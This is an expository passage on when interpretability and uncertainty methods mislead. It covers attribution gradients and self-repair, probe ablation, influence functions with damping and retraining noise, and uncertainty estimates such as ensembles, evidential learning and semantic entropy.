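Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the top 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

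Their method, GIM, changes how the program calculates gradients in three ways:

- **Softmax temperature.** It halves all the attention scores before computing the softmax gradient, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with different values then get more weight and stop the gradient from vanishing. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the values above, this more than triples the gradient.
- **Frozen normalization.** Many layers rescale their input to a standard size, so removing one component makes the others larger. GIM holds the scaling factor fixed.
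- **Halved products.** When a component feeds both factors of a product, such as query and key, the linear estimate counts it twice. For a product of 12 and 15 that both come from the same input, removing the input changes the result by 180, but the estimate is 360. GIM divides by two.

On a benchmark that measures how well a method finds the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, GIM averaged 2.13. The best version with integrated gradients averaged 1.56, plain attribution patching averaged 0.93, and random scoring averaged 0.27. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

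To find out which change mattered, Edin and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the scores that GIM gave to words. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers without the top-scoring words, and sufficiency how much it suffers with only those words. These are the averages over their 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
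|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The correction for attention self-repair therefore added little on this test. Most of the gain came from the other two changes, which earlier papers had proposed. The softmax temperature also relies on the assumption that a change to the network always affects all the interacting scores at once, which Edin and colleagues themselves call naive.

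### When other components compensate

Self-repair also happens between layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

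The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures were only weakly correlated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward layers normally lower the predicted word's score, and after an ablation they lowered it less.

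Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attention layer adds 4 to the score, a later one adds 1, and a feed-forward layer subtracts 2, for a total of 3. After ablating the first layer, the later one adds 3 instead of 1 and the feed-forward layer subtracts 1 instead of 2, for a total of 2. The score falls by only 1, although the ablated layer had contributed 4.

This model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and might be expected to produce backups. The compensation must therefore have another cause. The other attention layers hardly changed, which suggests that a few specific layers act as backups.

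A small total effect means that the model can do without the layer, though the layer may still have contributed in the normal run. The direct effect measures that contribution, but it too can be zero for a component that matters. Kramár and colleagues note that a component at any position except the last has no direct effect on the next word, however important it is to the components that produce the word.

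### Removing one direction from the activations

Researchers often combine probes with ablation. They train a probe to read a property, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and check whether the model still performs its task. If it does, they conclude that the model does not use the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) tested whether removing the direction actually removes the property.

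The test is to train a new probe on the activations after the ablation. Jiang ran it on small networks of five types, including transformers and LSTMs. The networks had learned three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones (parity), combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

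An ablation can show no effect for a property the network depends on, because the network can store that property more than once. Suppose the activations are h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the network's later layers use the second number, task performance doesn't change, even though the network depends on y. Performance collapses if they use the first, even though y is still available. A large drop therefore shows that the network was reading that direction, but not that it needs the property to be available.

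Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. For the parity and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced the model's above-chance performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing an equal number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Removing one direction had suggested that these networks hardly used the property, but removing the whole set indicated that they relied on it.

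The tenth combination, a Mamba network on parity, lost only 46% on average. In one of its four runs, removing 23 directions brought the new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, close to chance, and the network still solved the task. The ablation had worked in that run, so the zero showed that the network did not need a linear representation of parity at that layer. It could still have used a nonlinear one, which this procedure does not remove.

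The result was less clear for larger models. In two pretrained language models with about 130 and 160 million parameters, removing 256 of 768 directions reduced performance on parity by 89% and 71%. But the new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so the property was often still partly readable.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients gives a sensible answer of 0.5 in the running example, but this does not mean that y responds to a small change in x₁. The gradient correctly measures that response as 0. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this mismatch is general. They mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

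The theorem covers questions about how a model f behaves near an input x when one feature changes by at most δ. A user might ask, for example, whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan. It applies to every attribution method with two properties, and both integrated gradients and the standard Shapley method, SHAP, have them:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
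- **Linearity.** If f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

There are two further assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighborhood of x, as a black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior near x with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models.

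Under these assumptions, for any two behaviors near x, any rule that uses only the attribution scores to tell them apart does no better than chance in the worst case. Its worst-case false-alarm rate and worst-case miss rate add up to at least 1.

In a model with one feature, completeness makes the feature's score f(x) − f(x′) for a single baseline x′. Suppose x is 5 and x′ is 0. One model's output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature goes from 0 to 4, then rises with slope 1 and passes through 0 at 5. A second model is the first with its sign flipped, and a third always outputs 0. The feature's score at x = 5 is 0 in all three, even though near 5 the first model rises, the second falls and the third is flat. In general, changing f far from x can produce any score without altering how f behaves near x. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

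The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could show which direction to move a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to chance.

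The theorem shows that satisfying both properties, as integrated gradients and SHAP do, does not make a method's scores informative about local behavior. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that integrated gradients is the only method in certain classes that meets various sets of such requirements. This makes it a principled choice but doesn't change what can be learned from its scores.

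*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it concerns complex models with many linear pieces, but the counterexample above has only two. The paper gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the running example, the group of x₁ and x₂ would score 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also explain that gradients are perfectly reliable for sufficiently small changes, and that a user can test larger changes by running the model on many modified inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. A test with n random modifications never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it detects a real one with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% for n = 5.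 The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 runs.

### Checking a zero

The most direct way to check a zero gradient is to change the input by a realistic amount. In the running example, lowering both inputs from 1 doesn't change y until they fall below 0.5. In the softmax example, moving g from 10 to 5 lowers the weight by less than 0.01. A researcher should therefore try changes of several sizes, up to the full difference between two real inputs.

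When a model has millions of components, researchers can use attribution patching to select candidates and then patch those individually. This reveals which candidates' effects were overestimated, but it misses components that were not selected because their effects were underestimated. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components. They compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component, and calculate an upper limit on the effects that the estimates could have missed.

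Ablating random subsets can also reveal redundancy. If each input in the running example is ablated with probability p, then ablating x₁ has an average effect of size p, because it changes the output only when x₂ is ablated too. With p = 0.1 the average effect is 0.1, while ablating x₁ alone gives zero. Testing every pair takes many runs, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. A faster way to find likely backups is to check which later layers contribute more after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, and then ablate those layers as well.

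Joint ablation needs a control of the same size, because removing enough of a network will damage it whatever the removed parts do. In Jiang's bracket task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced a transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison was much clearer at 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced performance by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%. If the purpose is to remove a property, researchers should also use a new probe to check that it is gone.

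For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the main check is repeating the calculation with several baselines. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged the scores over baselines made by shuffling each sequence, which preserves its composition but not its order. A second check is comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). If they differ, the program used too few steps along the path. If f(x) and f(x′) are equal, the scores must add up to zero however the network works, and the researcher needs a different baseline.

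## When do influence functions stop telling training examples apart?

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without one training example. They give every example a score, so they always produce a ranking. That ranking can stop reflecting the effects of retraining when a term added to stabilize the calculation outweighs the information in it. Random differences between training runs can also hide the effect of removing a single example, in which case comparing the scores with actual retraining doesn't show whether they are accurate.

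### Deriving the score

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i for a model with parameters θ, and let θ* be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the score of an example z as follows:

1. Add ε times the loss on z to the average loss, and call the new minimum θ_ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the trained model. Setting ε = −1/n removes z, because z accounts for 1/n of the average.
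2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ_z(θ_ε) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H(dθ/dε) + g_z = 0. Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature.
4. Solve for the change in parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_z.
5. Multiply by −1/n, the value of ε that removes z, and by g_q, the gradient of the loss on a query q whose answer the researcher wants to explain:

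change in query loss ≈ (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A positive score means that removing z would make the model worse on the query. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example.

The approximation is very good in simple models. Suppose a model is just the average height of 100 people, fitted by least squares, and that average is 170 cm. The formula predicts that removing a person who is 190 cm tall lowers the average by 0.200 cm. The true figure is 0.202 cm.

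Step 2 assumes that training reached a true minimum, and step 4 assumes that H has an inverse. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The formula divides by the curvature in each direction, so it divides by zero where the loss is flat. Where the curvature is −0.01, it multiplies by −100, which gives a large score with the wrong sign.

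### Damping

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If h_j is the curvature in direction j, and q_j and z_j are the parts of the two gradients that lie along it, the score becomes

Σⱼ q_j z_j / (h_j + λ)

Each direction therefore has a weight of 1/(h_j + λ). For a model with only two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.01, the weights are:

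| Damping λ | Weight at curvature 100 | Weight at curvature 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 910 |
| 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |

At λ = 10,000, the curvature hardly matters, and the ranking of examples can reverse. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), example A's gradient is (10, 0.1) and example B's is (1, 1). B scores 9.1 and A scores 1.0 at λ = 0.1, but A scores five times as high as B at λ = 10,000.

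Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the damped score as g_q·g_z/λ, the dot product of the two gradients divided by λ, minus a correction for curvature. As λ grows, the correction shrinks roughly as 1/λ² while the first term shrinks as 1/λ, so eventually the dot product alone determines the ranking. Some researchers use the dot product deliberately, under the name GradSim, because it takes little compute. But someone who sets λ too high gets the same ranking while believing that it accounts for curvature.

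Losing the curvature can make training examples harder to tell apart. In the common Gauss-Newton approximation, which builds H from the training gradients, the curvature in a direction is the sum of the squared gradients of all training examples along it. Curvature is therefore usually high in directions where many examples have large gradients. Dividing by the curvature gives less weight to these shared directions, so the differences between examples count for more. Without this step, the shared directions can dominate, and examples with large gradients can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

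### Choosing the damping

Researchers compare settings by how well the scores predict the results of retraining, and the standard measure of this is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and record its output on a query each time. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over queries. Because the LDS uses only ranks, it would be the same even if all the predicted changes were a thousand times too large.

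*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-scale study of how hyperparameters such as damping affect attribution, as measured by the LDS. It tested several methods on handwritten digits, photographs and text, with 50 retrained models per experiment. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Too little damping can be as harmful as too much, because nearly flat directions then get very large weights and small errors in them dominate the score.

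Other settings interacted with damping. Many methods compress gradients to save memory, and earlier work had found that one of them, TRAK, got worse when it kept more dimensions. Wang and colleagues traced this to insufficient damping, and once they tuned it, keeping more dimensions improved the results. The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Gradients from the fifth training epoch worked best for the digits but poorly for the photographs. The theory assumes a fully trained model, yet further training sometimes lowered the LDS, and Wang and colleagues did not explain why.

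Tuning by LDS defeats the purpose of influence functions, because it requires the retraining that they are supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an indicator that needs only gradients from the trained model. If f_j is the gradient of the model's output on a test example along direction j, define

t_k = Σⱼ h_j f_j² / (h_j + λ)ᵏ

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1 and tends to 1 as the damping λ grows and the score turns into a dot product. They choose the λ that brings the average ξ over test examples closest to 0.5. In six settings, this gave a much better LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best possible. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently for any percentile they tried. The evidence for 0.5 is empirical, and 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well.

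### Bayesian influence functions

Avoiding the Hessian does not remove the need for damping. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample many parameter settings near the trained parameters θ* and record the loss on the training example and on the query at each one. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example is influential. The score is minus their covariance because it describes the effect of giving the example more weight rather than removing it.

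To keep the samples near the trained model, the sampling distribution includes a penalty on distance:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

If the total loss is roughly quadratic near θ*, with Hessian H, this is a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. To first order, the two losses change by g_z·(θ − θ*) and g_q·(θ − θ*), so their covariance is

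g_qᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ g_z

This is the damped influence score, with γ in place of λ. If γ is very large, the samples stay very close to θ*, and the covariance again reduces to a dot product. The sampled version also captures higher-order effects, which the classical formula omits.

When Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers, the Bayesian scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, and both consistently did better than GradSim. On a small language model, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They also acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose γ.

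### Approximating the curvature

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, so nobody can compute or invert it directly. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, separated the usual approximation into steps and measured what each one costs:

- **Gauss-Newton** ignores the curvature of the network itself and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs.
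- **Block-diagonal** ignores interactions between layers.
- **EK-FAC** describes the curvature within each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the size of the curvature in each of the resulting directions.
- **K-FAC** omits that correction and assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent.

The experiments used small networks that classify 8×8 images of digits, for which the exact Hessian is practical to compute, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Better approximations generally had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and Gauss-Newton scored highest, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

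Approximation errors did not lower LDS in proportion to their size. After ten epochs of training, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton accounted for 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the total drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for 5% of the total drop. A curvature approximation that works on a fully trained model may therefore fail on an early checkpoint.

Even two implementations of the same approximation can rank training examples differently. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC to a language model. One of them compresses the query gradients so that many queries fit in memory. Its rank correlation with the others was only 0.20 to 0.75 over 16 pairs of queries per grammatical property, but the share of relevant sentences in its top ten was always within six percentage points of the best method's. A list can therefore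 be useful overall even if the exact ranks depend on the implementation.

### How retraining noise hides a single example

Two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose removing one example changes the expected loss on a query by δ, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10δ. If a researcher trains k models with the example and k without it, all from independent random seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10δ√(2/k), so k must be 800 for δ to equal two standard errors.

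Even with 800 seeds per condition, the measured difference falls short of two standard errors half the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,600 seeds per condition. Testing each of 10,000 examples with 800 seeds would take about eight million training runs.

Most studies instead correlate predicted and actual changes over many examples or subsets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the formula for how noise weakens this correlation. Let r be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance that comes from changing the data. If the true correlation is ρ and the researcher averages k seeds for each data set, the expected correlation is about

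ρ / √(1 + r/k)

Vary and colleagues measured r for random subsets of three data sets. The table shows the highest correlation a perfect attribution method could reach. The last row is the invented example above, where the noise is ten times as large as the effect, so r = 100.

| What the researcher changes | r | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 400 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets, BERT on questions (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
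| Subsets, GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Subsets, image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Single examples, invented | 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

With one seed, a perfect method would score 0.10 in the last row and a useless one would score 0. A researcher with a few dozen examples could not tell the two apart, so the experiment would not show whether the attribution method works, whatever correlation it produced.

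### Leave-one-out correlations with many seeds

Basu and colleagues (2020) reported that influence estimates for neural networks often disagreed with leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers remove one example and train again. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this disagreement was noise, though many readers had taken it as evidence that influence functions do not work in deep learning.

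In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it with single examples removed. The predicted effects of removal had almost no correlation with the effects measured in individual retrained models. When the measured effects were averaged over more seeds, the correlation rose steadily, approaching 0.9 with several hundred seeds. The effects of removing single examples were real and predictable, but tiny.

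The predictions in this experiment came from unrolled differentiation, a more computationally intensive method that follows an example's effect through every step of training. The result therefore supports influence functions only indirectly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two methods by proving that if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles at a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence formula, except in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem does not require convexity or a unique minimum, but it has other technical conditions, including one on how fast training converges. In a test on the concrete data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

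Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose predicting how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models rather than one model. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On the concrete data, they ranked random groups of examples by their effect on the average and again by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups. Influence functions predicted changes in variance poorly in their tests, so an example with a low score may still affect how reliably training works.

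### Correcting for noise with two seeds

Vary and colleagues found a way to correct for noise that takes less compute than averaging over hundreds of seeds. They train at least two models on each subset, estimate the noise from how much the models differ, and subtract its contribution from the total variance. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with this correction gave a less biased result than 20 seeds averaged without it. The corrected method needed between a fifth and a half as many training runs to reproduce the standard five-seed LDS.

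This makes it practical to validate an attribution method on subsets, but it does not show whether any particular example's score is right. The procedure can also fail silently. If the estimated noise is at least as large as the total variance, there is no signal variance left to divide by, and the procedure returns a correlation of exactly 0. By a rough calculation, for 100 data sets with r = 100 and two seeds each, this would happen nearly half the time even for a perfect attribution method. A researcher who gets a 0 should check the estimated signal variance before concluding that the method failed.

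### A different question from retraining

Bae and colleagues gave another reply to the critics in 2022, in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* As Hong and colleagues summarize it, practical influence estimates often resemble the answer to a different problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This problem starts from the finished model, rather than retraining from scratch, and reduces the weight of one example, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and predictions. Damping acts as the penalty on parameters because, as Kreer and colleagues point out, adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to penalizing distance from the trained parameters.

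The reply helps a user who cares about the existing model. For example, a developer might want to weaken an unwanted behavior with a short round of further training, and need to know which examples to act on. Retraining noise doesn't matter in this case because the developer won't retrain. Even a heavily damped score has a clear meaning here. If one small step changes the parameters by η·g_z, which raises the loss on z, the loss on the query changes by about η times the dot product of the gradients for z and the query.

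This reply does not help a user who plans to delete data and train again, or who must decide how much an author's work contributed to a model's abilities. A score can be correct for the local question and still be wrong for these purposes, because a new model might learn the same behavior from other examples. The reply also does not prove that a score is correct for the local question. To test that, a researcher has to carry out the penalized training and compare the result with the prediction.

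### Testing whether the top examples have the right property

Many people use influence functions simply to find the texts from which a language model learned something, but early results were discouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that in 2022 Akyürek and colleagues searched for the training texts behind facts a model had learned, and that BM25 beat the gradient-based method they tested. BM25 is a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. It also beat TrackStar, a newer influence method, in a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues. Also in 2025, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found a document supporting the fact among the 500 top-ranked documents in only 30% to 55% of cases.

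These studies assumed that a model learns a fact from texts that state it. If the assumption is false, a good attribution method would look like a bad one. In 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues published a study that tests the assumption first:

1. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and used a filter to remove every training sentence that has it.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data.
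3. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences plausibly explain the difference.
4. They checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the ranking used the difference between a training sentence's influence on the two. Sindlinger and colleagues compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the two largest models:

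| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" or "all" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% | lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, trained on mixed public texts | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

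K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was weakest throughout. GradSim's weakness fits the theory, since GradSim is the limit in which damping erases the curvature. On grammar, increasing K-FAC's damping from 0.01 to 0.1 of the average curvature raised the average share only slightly, from 52.7% to 54.1%.

BM25 got a perfect score on "himself" and "herself", but it just had to search for the word, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in that word. The same design hurts BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 finds sentences about France that do not mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence.

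Ranking by the correct sentence alone is also closer to practice, because users rarely have a matching incorrect sentence. The influence methods gave similar rankings with or without the incorrect sentence for "there are", questions and facts, but the correct sentence alone was not enough for "himself" and "anymore". In those cases, a user who ranks examples by the correct sentence alone might get a list that looks reliable but has little to do with the property.

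Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact from Wikipedia, 66% on average mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the irrelevant text to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length. The step prevents examples with large gradients from dominating, but it also gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

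Facts were also hard to isolate. On Wikipedia, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points from a baseline of 20.5%, and only 261 facts passed the third step. The models were trained with one seed for each amount of data, so results on some of those 261 facts may have changed because of retraining noise rather than the missing sentences.

A high ranking can be correct even when the sentence lacks the property. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC often ranked sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" highly, and a model could plausibly learn from them that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Only removing such sentences can show whether they matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

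## When does an uncertainty estimate ignore what the model knows?

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it is higher for a model's wrong answers than for its right ones. But a model's uncertainty can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the question, as in predicting a fair coin toss, so more knowledge would not remove it.

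Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both as parts of a model's expected loss. If p is the model's probability for each answer and p\* the true probability, then

−Σ p\* ln p = −Σ p\* ln p\* + Σ p\* ln(p\*/p)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which is zero only if p equals p\*. For a fair coin, the aleatoric part is 0.69 nats. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% has no epistemic uncertainty, while one that gives it 90% has 0.51 nats. In practice, nobody knows p\*, so researchers have to estimate the epistemic part indirectly.

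### Ensembles whose members agree

One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. They should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ on unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

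Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed that this measure of disagreement shrinks towards zero as each ensemble member averages more networks. Suppose the networks' probabilities for "yes" vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The disagreement is then about twice the variance, or 0.08 nats. Averaging 64 independent networks divides the variance by 64, so an ensemble whose members are each such an average has a disagreement of about 0.001 nats, although none of the networks has seen any more data.

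The networks still disagree, but the disagreement is within each group. The total disagreement among all the networks is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them, so comparing only the group averages leaves out the second part. Kirsch tested this on 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. On photographs of house numbers, unlike anything in the training data, disagreement between groups fell sharply as the groups grew.

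Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. In networks that classify handwritten digits, greater width reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch acknowledges that there are other possible explanations. Splitting large networks into smaller ones could recover some of the lost disagreement.

An uncertainty estimate can remain informative even when it shrinks sharply. In the digit experiment, the uncertainty of wider networks separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, although the average gap between the two had shrunk. If averaging divides the disagreement on every input by about the same factor, it preserves the ranking of inputs. But if a developer copies an alarm threshold from a smaller model, the larger model's uncertainty may never reach it. Developers need to reset the threshold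 for each model, using inputs known to be unfamiliar.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty with one network. The network outputs a distribution over probabilities. For example, it might put the probability of "cat" at 0.7, give or take 0.1. The spread should narrow with more training data.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of these methods it does not. Let η₁ to η_C be the true probabilities of the C classes for some input. With the usual uniform prior and classification loss, the best possible output is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

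1 + νη₁, …, 1 + νη_C

where ν is a constant that the developer chooses before training. By comparison, ordinary Bayesian updating adds to each 1 the number of times that class has occurred. The constant ν therefore acts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, and the real number does not appear in the formula.

Here is the spread for two classes when the true probability of the first is 0.7 and ν = 10:

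| Observations of this input | Bayesian standard deviation | Evidential standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.131 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.131 |

The evidential spread varies between inputs, but it follows aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. With ν = 10, it is 0.14 when the two classes are equally likely and 0.08 when one is certain. The theorem assumes a perfect fit with unlimited data, so a real network may deviate from it.

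Evidential methods nevertheless do well on benchmarks that test whether a network recognizes unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods work as detectors of such inputs, and some versions are trained to return a wide distribution on them. As a remedy, they propose training several models on random resamples of the data, then training one network to reproduce the models' disagreement. This takes more compute, but the spread then reflects how much the predictions depend on the particular training data.

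### Consistent wrong answers

With language models, researchers usually sample several answers from the same model instead of training an ensemble. Semantic entropy, a widely used score, is the entropy of these answers after they are grouped by meaning. If ten samples all give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69 nats.

A model that has learned a false fact may give the same wrong answer ten times, and its semantic entropy will then be 0, just as it would be for a fact the model knows. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts wrong answers by how often they recur and how much probability the model assigns to their words. When both are high, neither repeated sampling nor the model's probabilities reveal the error. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing answers across several models of similar size, which can help unless the other models have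 learned the same false fact.

Tomov and colleagues explain why scores based on variation still work well when each question has one right answer. The epistemic uncertainty is then −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the right answer gets at most 50%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. A model that gives one answer 95% probability has a loss of 0.05 if that answer is right and at least 3.0 if it is wrong. If the model's average loss is 0.3, it can make such confident errors on at most 10% of questions. If it is that confident on 80% of questions, at most 12.5% of its confident answers are wrong. This limits how common confident errors are in the test data, but it does not help a user find them and may not hold for other kinds of questions.

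### Questions with several right answers

High entropy no longer guarantees high epistemic uncertainty when a question has more than one right answer. Asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes, a model might give three drugs a probability of one third each. If all three are equally good answers, the model's epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only one is right, its epistemic uncertainty is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Any score computed from the model's probabilities alone is the same in both cases.

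Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem exists for every set of probabilities. With K possible answers, the true distribution could match the model's exactly, or it could put all its probability on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability. That lowest probability is at most 1/K, so in the second case the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K.

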